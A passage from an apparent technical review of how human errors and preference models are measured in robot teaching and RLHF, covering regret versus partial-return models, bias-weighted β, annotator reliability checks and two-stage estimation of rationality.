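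People who learned to turn the wheel by the right amount became worse at timing, while those who received misleading instructions about the amount improved their timing. An experimenter who coaches someone on one kind of error therefore cannot assume that an earlier estimate of that person's other errors still holds. In the second experiment, with 39 people, instructions about both amount and timing improved feedback more than no instructions did.

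Repeating the calibration drives after every round of coaching takes time, so the researchers trained a second network to predict a person's new code from her latest corrections, her previous codes and the instructions she had heard. The network doesn't need known answers for the latest drives. But it was trained on data from people who had repeated the calibration drives, which have known answers, and every new person still completes those drives once at the start.

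The third experiment tested this predictor on 60 people, who taught cars three new routes. On the third route, coached people's cars stopped closer to the goal than uncoached people's (p = .045). When everyone repeated the calibration drives at the end, coached people had improved significantly more in how far they turned the wheel, but not in timing. The predicted codes were only weakly related to how well the cars drove (ρ = .23). All coaching came from the predictor, so the experiment cannot show whether updating the codes worked better than coaching from the first calibration alone.

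Coaching also makes it more important to distinguish errors from preferences. The group given misleading instructions followed them, even though doing so made its feedback worse. A person who likes to leave extra room around obstacles might likewise stop doing so when a robot tells her that she is turning too far. Her later behaviour would then contain less evidence of that preference, and an observer could not recover it by discarding the correction and returning to the raw data.

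### Making corrections easier to give

Later researchers have often changed how people give corrections instead of measuring each person's errors. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for teaching robots to handle objects, lets an operator take control when the robot fails, see the effect of each movement, and then hand control back. A survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), reports that most current approaches let the person decide when to step in. Botti, who co-developed both versions of MIND MELD, later built a system in which the robot explains its failure when someone intervenes (*Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios*, 2024).

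Another option is to rely less on the exact correction. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) learns a set of acceptable actions by comparing the person's action with what the robot was doing. If a car is steering straight and someone turns the wheel hard to the left, the method can learn that the car should go further left without treating the exact angle as correct. This could make over-correcting less harmful without any calibration. It would help less with late corrections, which can point the wrong way by the time they arrive. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) extends this approach to the robot's earlier drives, using later versions of the robot to suggest better actions for the situations in those drives.

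*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) comes closer to MIND MELD's aim of recovering what an imperfect teacher meant. Its method fits a simple policy to the overall trend in someone's demonstrations, using actions she might have been trying to show as well as those she took. It needs no right answers or extra labels, but it assumes that the intended behaviour is simpler than the demonstrations. If someone deliberately takes a complicated route, the method could treat her preference as noise.

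## Using known rewards to find out how people compare two courses of action

Ghosal and colleagues chose the form of the human model in advance and used known goals to estimate β within it. Known goals can also test whether the form is right. Such a test matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person typically watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which she prefers. To learn rewards from her answers, the observer needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that she prefers one segment to the other given a reward function. The usual models share the Boltzmann formula but define a segment's value differently.

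### Two ways to score a segment

Most researchers use partial return, the sum of the rewards collected along the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best available. When nothing is left to chance, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

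Here V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. A segment with no mistakes has zero regret, and each mistake increases the regret. The person is more likely to prefer the segment with less regret.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 at the goal, where the trip ends. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. In segment A, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up one coin, for a partial return of −2. In segment B, it drives three moves towards the goal and finds no coins, for a partial return of −3.

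A's partial return is one point higher than B's. But after A the vehicle is eight moves from the goal and can finish with at most 40 points, while after B it can still finish with 45. A therefore has a regret of 5 and B has none. With β at 1, someone who judges by partial return picks A 73% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks B 99% of the time.

An observer who assumes the wrong model can get even the sign of a reward wrong. Suppose the person judges by regret and the observer assumes she judges by partial return. Both segments have three moves, so under partial return they differ only in the coin. To explain why she avoids A so reliably, the observer has to conclude that a coin is worth about −5 points to her. Changing β would change the size of this inferred penalty but not its sign.

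The partial return and regret models agree if both segments start in the same place, end the trip and involve no chance. The choice between them therefore matters less for finished routes, like those that Ghosal and colleagues showed people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences between whole trajectories because regret required too much computation for its tasks and partial return would have given answers unlike those of real people.

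### Which model describes people better?

When the reward function is unknown, a preference for B could mean that the person judges by regret or that she dislikes coins. Knox and colleagues made the second explanation much less likely by teaching participants the rewards of a delivery game.

In the game, a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, a roadblock costs another $1, and the trip ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. The instructions described these amounts as the van's earnings and losses and told participants to maximise its profit. Between instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove it twice on the map used in the experiment. The dollars existed only in the game, and every participant received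 $5.

Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. They excluded 93 of the 143 people for doing poorly on a test of the rules or preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. These exclusions made it more likely that everyone in the data had understood the goal, but people who find such a game confusing may compare segments differently.

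Knox and colleagues scored each model's predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. They fitted the scale of the rewards separately for each model, which has the same effect as fitting β, so a wrong noise level alone does not explain partial return's worse score. But regret's advantage was small. Its score corresponds to giving a person's actual answer a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return.

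A more flexible model did better than either, with a score of 0.55. It gave separate weights to the value of the starting position, the rewards along the segment and the value of the final position. If the weight on the rewards is 1, the regret model weights the final position at 1 and the start at −1, while partial return weights both at 0. The fitted weights were 0.94 for the final position and −0.53 for the start. People gave the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards it earned on the way, but adjusted for the value of its starting position only about half as much as the regret model assumes.

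These weights can also be compared with those of a third model, described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In this model, a person values a segment by adding the rewards along it to those she expects afterwards, and ignores how good the start was. If she expects the best possible rewards, her weights are 1 for the final position and 0 for the start. The weights of participants in the delivery game were about halfway between this model's and regret's. The researchers had to know the rewards to find this, because they used them to calculate what each position was worth.

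### What the wrong model costs

Knox and colleagues then hid the rewards from a program and had it infer them from the preferences, once with each model. They divided the preferences into batches, learned a reward function from each batch and planned the best route under that function. They counted a plan as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best plan scores 1.

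Both models always produced near-optimal plans with batches of about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with batches of about 18 to 90. The researchers also tested the inferred rewards on 100 other maps with the same true rewards, where the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

This comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected some pairs in which one trip ended sooner than the other specifically to help it. Without those pairs, using only the first 1,437 preferences, partial return led to a plan that scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while regret led to one that scored 0.999.

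In the example with the coin, A and B both have three moves, so adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both partial returns by 6 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. But the vehicle now gains 1 point per move instead of losing 1, so it should drive around forever and never reach the goal. An observer who assumes partial return cannot tell these two reward functions apart by comparing segments of equal length, but one who assumes regret can, because the added points change which moves count as mistakes.

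Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from someone who judges by regret always reveal which policies are best for her, while answers from someone who judges by partial return may not. For example, someone who judges by partial return may always prefer winning a lottery to not playing, and not playing to losing, whether or not the prize is large enough to justify buying a ticket. Someone who judges by regret compares the decisions instead of the outcomes, so her answers show whether she thinks the ticket is worth buying.

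The regret model also has drawbacks. It takes longer to compute, and its results appear to suffer more when the model is wrong about how people judge. In simulations, an observer who assumed regret but learned from people who judged by partial return did worse than an observer who made the opposite mistake.

### The best possible future or the expected one

The regret model assumes that people judge a segment by the best outcome that could follow it. In the example, B is 5 points better than A only if the vehicle drives efficiently to the goal afterwards. Someone who expects it to make mistakes might judge differently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a clumsy one should go inland.

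Researchers proposed a model in which people judge each action by what they believe the machine can do. To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, while a third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

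Dandekar and colleagues didn't set the reward function, so the result has two possible explanations. The crashes may have made people doubt the car, which is the model's assumption, or they may have reminded people how much they care about safety. Participants' written comments about the car's skills were more negative after the crashes, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second. A version of the study with stated rewards, such as a fixed penalty for each crash and each minute of delay, could better distinguish the two explanations.

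### Changing the person to fit the model

If people don't judge by the model that an observer assumes, the observer can look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to judge by the assumed model. They wanted to change how people turned their values into answers without changing the values themselves. An observer could then choose a model because it is informative or easy to compute, even if people would not follow it naturally.

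The researchers used the delivery game and again taught everyone the rewards. In each experiment, one group received an intervention designed to make them judge by partial return, another received one designed to make them judge by regret, and a control group received neither. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model's choice, first for the control group and then for the group that the researchers tried to influence towards that model.

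| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model's quantities | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training in the same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In the first experiment, the screen showed each group the numbers they would need to follow one of the models. The 64 people in the partial-return group saw each segment's score. The 65 in the regret group saw the best possible score from the start, the best still possible after the segment, and the difference between them. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but their answers were much closer to their group's model than those of the 50 people in the control group.

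This method cannot help with an unknown reward function, because the program needs the rewards to calculate the numbers. People also don't always follow the numbers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of simulated robot movement and could see each segment's total reward as a guide for close cases. Most still sometimes chose the lower-scoring segment because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect.

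In the second experiment, the researchers trained groups of ten people to calculate the quantities themselves. The partial-return group learned to work out the "score so far". The regret group learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which gives the same ranking as regret when two segments start in the same place. Both groups studied a worked example, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs without feedback.

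Training shifted answers towards both models, but it also changed the question. The control group said which path they preferred, while the trained groups said which path had the highest score so far or the highest possible final score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking people for a calculation instead of a preference. People trained on partial return often disagreed with the rule they followed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

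Following the model more closely did not always lead to better inferences, because people's answers can still leave out information that the observer needs. Rewards learned from the answers of the group trained on regret produced near-optimal plans more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. Training on partial return had the opposite effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of pairs in which one trip ends early, and adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs improved the results.

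The third intervention changed only the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, but asking which "reflects better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them judge paths by their outcomes, including luck. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards comparing paths by regret, which ignores luck. Rewording a question takes little effort, but its effect is hard to predict without testing it on a task with a known goal.

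### Taking the training to a new game

An observer who wants to learn a task's unknown rewards cannot train people on that task, because giving them feedback requires knowing the right answers. The observer has to train them on a different task, and the training has to carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether it does by training people in the delivery game, then teaching them a space game with different rewards and asking them to compare segments from it.

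In the space game, the goal is to get a ship to Earth, which earns 50 points. An ordinary move subtracts 5 points and a move through an asteroid field subtracts 15. Gold adds 3 points, space junk subtracts 1, and a failed trip subtracts 100. Each group again had ten people. The control group learned both games but no rule for comparing segments.

The partial-return training carried over to the new game. After this training, 86.3% of answers matched the partial-return model, compared with 60.0% in the control group. The regret training made no measurable difference. After it, 72.6% of answers matched the regret model, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

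Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a survey afterwards, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for people trained on partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the quantity they had been taught at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for the other group. Both differences were statistically significant, though neither was significant in the experiment with only one game. Yet people trained on regret agreed with their rule more often, so they do not seem to have rejected it.

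This evidence fits fatigue but does not establish it. A rating of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. We might also expect tired people to answer less consistently than the control group, but the two groups matched the model equally often. Fatigue could explain this only if it cancelled the benefit of training almost exactly, or if people gave up on the calculation and went back to judging as they normally do. A decline in agreement over the 50 comparisons would be more direct evidence, but the researchers do not report whether agreement declined.

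Another explanation is that people understood the rule but did not know the new game well enough to apply it. They could calculate partial return by adding up the rewards they could see, but to calculate regret they also had to find the best route from wherever the ship stopped, on an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar costs. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection to the regret model in general, that it assumes people understand how the environment works. Practice in the space game might solve this problem, but rest would not.

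The training may also have had little room to improve people's answers. The control group's answers already matched regret 72.9% of the time, and even in the original game the trained group reached only 75.4%. If 75.4% was close to the limit, training could have added only two or three percentage points. With about 500 answers per group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance, even if every answer came from a different person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention this limited room for improvement. However, the partial-return group reached 86.3% in the space game, so the limit there may have been higher.

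Finally, the training may have replaced a good intuition with a difficult calculation. People in the control groups made choices fairly close to what regret predicts without calculating it. Trying to calculate the best possible final score may correct some intuitive mistakes but add errors in arithmetic or planning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to estimate regret intuitively instead, but have not tested this.

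Further experiments could separate these explanations. If fatigue was the problem, people should do better when they learn the space game on another day. If they didn't know the game well enough, more practice should help, and so should showing them the best score still possible from each position. Larger groups would make the results more reliable, because ten people may happen to differ in how they judge segments, whatever their training.

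Rewards learned from the regret group's answers in the space game still produced near-optimal plans more often than those learned from the control group's answers. The training may have improved answers to the most informative questions without raising the overall rate of agreement. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the difference between the groups by comparing curves, without a statistical test, so it could also be due to chance.

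The control groups provide more encouraging evidence about transfer. These participants had no training in how to compare segments, and their answers matched regret more often than partial return in both games, by 69% to 54% in the delivery game and by 73% to 60% in the space game. An observer who had used the delivery game to choose between the two models would therefore have chosen the better one for the space game. However, both games involve moving around a grid towards a goal worth 50 points, and participants knew the rewards in both.

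## Questions with known answers in human feedback on language models

Researchers could teach people every reward in the delivery game, but nobody can do that for a language model's replies, because no list of points covers everything that makes a reply good. However, some questions have right answers, so an experimenter can use them as known-goal tasks in which the goal is to pick the right answer and any other choice is an error.

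### One β for every comparison

Developers collect most preference data by showing people, called annotators, a prompt and two replies and asking which reply is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score r. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log logistic(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Boltzmann formula again, and the loss is smallest when the scores make the annotators' choices most probable. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

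Researchers usually set β to 1 for every comparison. Using a different value for all comparisons would only rescale the scores, but varying β between comparisons changes how strongly each one counts. When two replies have equal scores, a comparison with a β of 0.1 pushes the scores apart a tenth as strongly as one with a β of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews methods that give each annotator a separate β, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits the reward together with a β that varies with context.

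### Lowering β when an answer looks biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although everyone who fits it also fits the first. A reward model trained on their answers will learn to give the wrong answer a high score.

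In the method of Horter and colleagues, a second language model serves as a bias detector. It estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the program then calculates

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. With settings like these, the formula works almost like a switch that keeps or drops each comparison.

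Suppose four annotators answer the Linda problem and three get it wrong. If β is the same for all of them, the wrong answer scores higher. But if the detector gives each wrong choice a D of 0.5 and the right choice a D of 0.3, the three wrong choices have a combined weight of about 0.14, compared with 0.95 for the right one, so the right answer scores higher.

This works only if D depends on the answer as well as the question. Lowering β for every comparison about Linda would still leave three wrong choices against one right one. When Horter and colleagues tested a β that depended only on the question, the trained language model answered 9.4% of test questions correctly, about the same as with a fixed β. With a β that depended on the chosen answer, it answered 54.6%. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* had already proposed adjusting the preference formula for the likely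 reliability of feedback, but according to Horter and colleagues, that adjustment depended on the situation and not on the answer.

### Simulated annotators with known mistakes

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions. One has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The other has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, but they removed those about social stereotypes. They reduced each question to two answers, one correct or least biased and one that fitted the bias.

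They used the known answers to help set up the method, trying combinations of k and θ on validation questions and looking for those that best separated correct choices from biased ones. For the smaller set, however, they set θ to the median D. For the larger set, they also used 20 examples of each bias to find the biases for which the detector's scores were consistently backwards, and reversed the scores for those biases.

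A program created the preferences from the known answers, without human annotators. It marked the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. The researchers therefore calibrated a detector of biased answers, but did not estimate any person's reliability.

They then trained language models on these preferences and counted how often each gave the correct answer. The table shows the results on the larger set, where the model had scored 42.4% before this training.

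| Biased to correct preferences | Fixed β of 1 (% correct) | β adjusted for bias (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

With a fixed β, a three-quarters majority in the preferences produced a model that was wrong almost every time. This happens because training rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring answer rather than for copying the proportions in the data. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, as we would expect if they only rescale the scores. On the smaller set, the model answered 49.2% of questions correctly with the adjusted β and about 10% with a fixed β. The adjusted β's result was eight percentage points higher than the model's score before training, but with only 21 test questions, that gain could be due to chance.

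The improvement depended on the detector's accuracy. The trained model's accuracy rose by more than 80 points for each of the 21 biases on which the detector was right more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four biases on which the detector was close to chance. Across all the biases in the larger set, the detector alone identified the more biased answer 82% of the time, more often than the trained model gave the correct answer. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. A model trained directly on the detector's choices, without annotators, might have done as well or better.

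The method also works only if some annotators avoid the bias. If all four had got the Linda problem wrong, the reward model would still have learned the wrong answer, though more slowly.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which preferences to discount can be paternalistic. Their defence is that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That defence does not cover questions of taste, where D would be little more than another opinion.

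### Checking the annotators themselves

Experimenters can also use known answers to measure people's errors directly. Suppose an annotator labels replies as harmful or harmless, and the experimenter knows the right label for some of them. Among those, the annotator calls 95% of the harmful replies harmful, but also 60% of the harmless ones. When she calls a new reply harmful, the odds that it is harmful rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. When she calls it harmless, the odds that it is harmless rise by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8. The experimenter can describe the annotator's caution with two error rates, but not with a single β.

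Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate people's error rates without known answers. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) credits them with the first model for estimating workers' ability. In the version described in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a program first treats the majority's answer to each question as correct and calculates each person's error rates. It then uses those rates to re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate people, and repeats both steps until the results settle. With known answers, the program could calculate the error rates in one step.

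In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to preferences between replies. They assume each comparison has a true preference, which the program infers from the annotators' conflicting answers.

Methods like these can fail when most people make the same mistake. If three in four annotators fall for the Linda problem and similar questions, the program will start by treating their answers as correct, and the annotators who avoided the mistake will look the least reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which estimates a reliability for each comparison, likewise requires most comparisons to be reliable. Known answers avoid this problem because they don't depend on what most annotators say. The methods can also be overconfident on ordinary data, as Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026)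 found in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* when they tested Dawid and Skene's method and others like it on 39 sets of human labels.

Researchers often use known answers only to decide whose work to keep. *Play Favorites* (2025) removed any annotator who repeatedly failed such checks and had other people redo the work.

This kind of screening can improve judgements that have no official right answer. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, asked online workers to compare processed video clips with the originals on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Some clips had known answers to check the workers' ratings, but the researchers found that certain workers passed these checks without judging the picture. Of 26 workers with suspicious records, 15 passed the usual checks but failed once the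 researchers made the worse-looking clips the larger files.

They then designed checks whose answers could not be worked out from file details, and used them to decide whose other ratings to keep. Some of the other clips were compressed so lightly that viewers should not notice, so their average rating should have been near 0. It was −1.60 with no checks, −1.92 with the old checks and −0.09 with the new ones, which rejected 38.8% of submissions. Much of the gain probably came from excluding cheaters, so the result does not show that known answers can measure small differences in judgement between honest people.

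### What an easy question can measure

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) come closer to calibrating annotators of language models. In one version of their model, each annotator has a parameter β between 0 and 1 that reflects how committed they are to the work. The researchers recommend estimating β from comparisons that look like the others but have an almost certain answer.

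In one experiment, 90 people were each asked to choose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks with known answers, and people earned a bonus for getting both right. For half of the participants, the checks looked like ordinary comparisons. Those who passed them chose correctly in 92.2% of the other comparisons, and those who failed did so in 81.1%. For the other half, the checks told people which reply to select. These checks separated good annotators from poor ones less well, since those who passed chose correctly in 90.3% of the other comparisons and those who failed in 83.3%.

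The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed clear answers to measure accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that performance on one set of easy questions predicts performance on another, but not whether it predicts performance on close comparisons.

The checks were also too easy to measure β well. The researchers chose comparisons for which a reward model gave the better reply a probability above 0.9999. With β at 1, that implies a reward gap of at least 9.2 points. An annotator with a β of 0.5 would still be right 99% of the time, so two such questions, or even 20, would hardly distinguish her from someone with a β of 1. Harder questions would distinguish the two annotators better but have less certain answers, and a careful annotator may disagree with the experimenter.

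Easy questions are better suited to detecting inattention. Suppose an annotator pays attention to a share η of comparisons and guesses on the rest. She will answer an obvious question correctly with probability (1 + η)/2, so someone who pays attention 60% of the time gets 80% right. Her accuracy on obvious questions can therefore be used to estimate how often she pays attention, but not how well she can tell similar responses apart when she does.

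### When there is no right answer

The main objection to using these checks more widely is that someone can be accurate about facts and still have no settled view on matters of taste or value. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale. They gave identical replies the top rating in 46 of 48 cases. But when they saw ordinary pairs a second time, in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, though some of the changes may have been a single point.

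The inconsistency can be much larger when values are involved. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two existing sets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another saw two wordings of a request for help in dangerously overriding a reactor's controls, and rated the harm of one at 100 and the other at 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

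If reliability varies by topic, one score per person will miss much of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how widely each annotator's harm ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. Differences between topics accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in this measure as differences between annotators. But even a perfectly consistent person should give widely varying ratings to a topic that includes both mild and severe requests, so the result overstates how much people's consistency depends on the topic, by an unknown amount.

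Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that checking annotators against the developers' answers makes sense if their job is to apply the developers' judgement to new cases. But if their job is to represent the public, an annotator who disagrees with the developers may be doing it well, and removing her makes the data less representative. Screening for consistency can also change the result. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

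The best reply to the objection is to compare annotators with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing people some comparisons twice and counting how often they give the same answer. *ARTICLE* (2024) also uses self-consistency to judge annotators of offensive speech, so that people with unusual but stable views can remain in the annotator pool.

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain why this can work better than having an expert check the answers. Suppose opinion divides 60 to 40 on a typical comparison, among experts as well as annotators. A fully attentive annotator will then agree with an expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses will agree 50% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even a checker who knew exactly how opinion divided on every comparison would need 100 to 500 answers to assess one annotator reasonably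 well. Agreement between an annotator's own two answers is much more informative:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is again the share of comparisons she attends to, and δ measures how unsettled her views are on those. If δ is 0.2, a fully attentive annotator repeats her answer 90% of the time, while one who guesses still does so only 50% of the time.

But the repeated answers identify only the product η(1 − δ), just as ordinary choices identify only the product of β and the reward difference. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, the product is 0.6. She may have firm views (δ = 0) and pay attention 60% of the time (η = 0.6), or always pay attention (η = 1) and have unsettled views (δ = 0.4). Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that δ is small, but Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this for questions about values.

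The first annotator would get 80% of easy questions with known answers right and the second would get all of them right, so an experimenter who used both kinds of check could tell the annotators apart. This would work only if people paid as much attention to the easy questions as to the others.

Neither check would reveal a consistent bias on a question without a right answer. A rater who always prefers the longer reply will give the same answer when a question is repeated, and may answer every easy question correctly. The experimenter would still have to decide whether the rater is making a mistake or likes long replies.

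## Fixing the error estimate or fitting it together with the reward

An observer with calibration data still has to decide whether to fix the error estimate before looking at choices that depend on unknown rewards, or to use those choices to estimate error too.

Call the choices a person makes on known-goal tasks D₁, and the reward function the experimenter stated r₀. Call the choices that depend on her own, unknown reward function D₂. A likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed choices. Two-stage estimation maximises one likelihood and then another:

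β̂ = the β that maximises P(D₁ | r₀, β)

r̂ = the reward function r that maximises P(D₂ | r, β̂)

Joint estimation maximises a single likelihood over both unknowns, and can do without known-goal tasks:

(r̂, β̂) = the pair that maximises P(D₂ | r, β)

An observer who has both kinds of data can also pool them:

(r̂, β̂) = the pair that maximises P(D₁ | r₀, β) × P(D₂ | r, β)

If every choice is between two options, each P is the product, over all the choices, of logistic(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]).

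Fitting β and the reward together uses all the evidence. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) note in *Better together?* that this is the best way to learn when every part of the model is right. The reason to fix β first is that the model of what the person wants may be wrong.

### A preference the model leaves out

Suppose a person with a β of 2 values short routes and quiet routes equally, but the observer's model includes only length. The shorter route is always one unit better on length. In half of her choices, it is also one unit quieter, so it is two units better overall and she picks it 98% of the time. In the other half, it is one unit noisier, so the differences cancel and she picks it 50% of the time. Overall, she picks the shorter route 74% of the time.

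The observer's model predicts that she will pick it with probability logistic(β × w), where w is the weight on length.

| What the observer assumes | β | Length weight w | Predicted share of shorter routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is 1, β is unknown | 1.05 | 1 | 74% |
| β is 2 (from calibration), w is 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| β is 2 (from calibration), w is unknown | 2 | 0.53 | 74% |

In the first row, joint estimation matches the overall rate, and the observer takes her liking for quiet as carelessness. In the second, the observer expects about 88 short routes in 100 choices and sees about 74, a gap of more than four standard errors. From this gap, the observer can tell that the model is wrong, perhaps because it is missing a feature or because β changed between tasks.

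In the third row, the observer also has to estimate the length weight, which falls to 0.53, and the misfit disappears. Pooling the data gives the same answer because w can compensate for any β. The route choices then give no information about β, and the calibration choices alone determine it. The pooled and two-stage estimates therefore differ only if something else fixes the scale of the reward, such as a known price or a rule that all reward functions have the same length.

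Fixing β can even make the inferred reward worse. For example, she would pay a toll worth 0.75 units to save one unit of length, but an observer who has inferred a weight of 0.53 will conclude that she wouldn't. Her choices between routes look noisier than her choices on known-goal tasks because the model of those routes leaves out something she cares about. A β measured on tasks where nothing was left out is therefore too high for that model.

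An observer who cannot determine the scale could vary the length gap instead. When the shorter route is two units shorter, she picks it 94% of the time. No single value of β × w gives both 74% and 94%, and the best-fitting value predicts 77% and 92%. But these differences are small, and the observer would need several hundred choices at each gap to detect them reliably.

### How much calibration is enough

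Fixing β also means fixing any mistake in the estimate. If the experimenter estimates β from n choices between options that differ by a known d points, and the person picks the better one with probability p, the standard error is roughly

1 / [d × √(n × p × (1 − p))]

With a β of 1 and a difference of 1 point between the options, the standard error of the estimate is 0.45 after 25 choices and 0.23 after 100. After 25 choices, the experimenter can hardly tell a β of 1 from one of 0.5 or 1.5. Using questions with a difference of 2.4 points, which the participant would get right about 92% of the time, lowers the standard error after 25 choices to 0.30.

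*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) splits the resulting error in the reward into two parts. The first comes from estimating the product of β and the reward, and it shrinks as the observer collects more choices about the unknown reward. The second is proportional to the relative error in β, and collecting more of those choices doesn't reduce it.

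Suppose she picks A over B in 88 of 100 choices, so β times the difference in reward is about 2, give or take 15%. If 25 calibration choices gave a β of 1, give or take 45%, then A is worth 2 points more than B, give or take about 48%. Another 900 choices between A and B would reduce that 48% only to 45%, while another 75 calibration choices would reduce it to 27%.

An observer who treats the estimate of β as exact will report an uncertainty of 15%. Suppose a robot can fetch her A or B, and fetching A loses 3 more points than fetching B. The observer will be more than 99.9% sure that the robot should fetch B. If the observer allowed for the uncertainty in β, they would put the chance that it should fetch A at roughly one in four.

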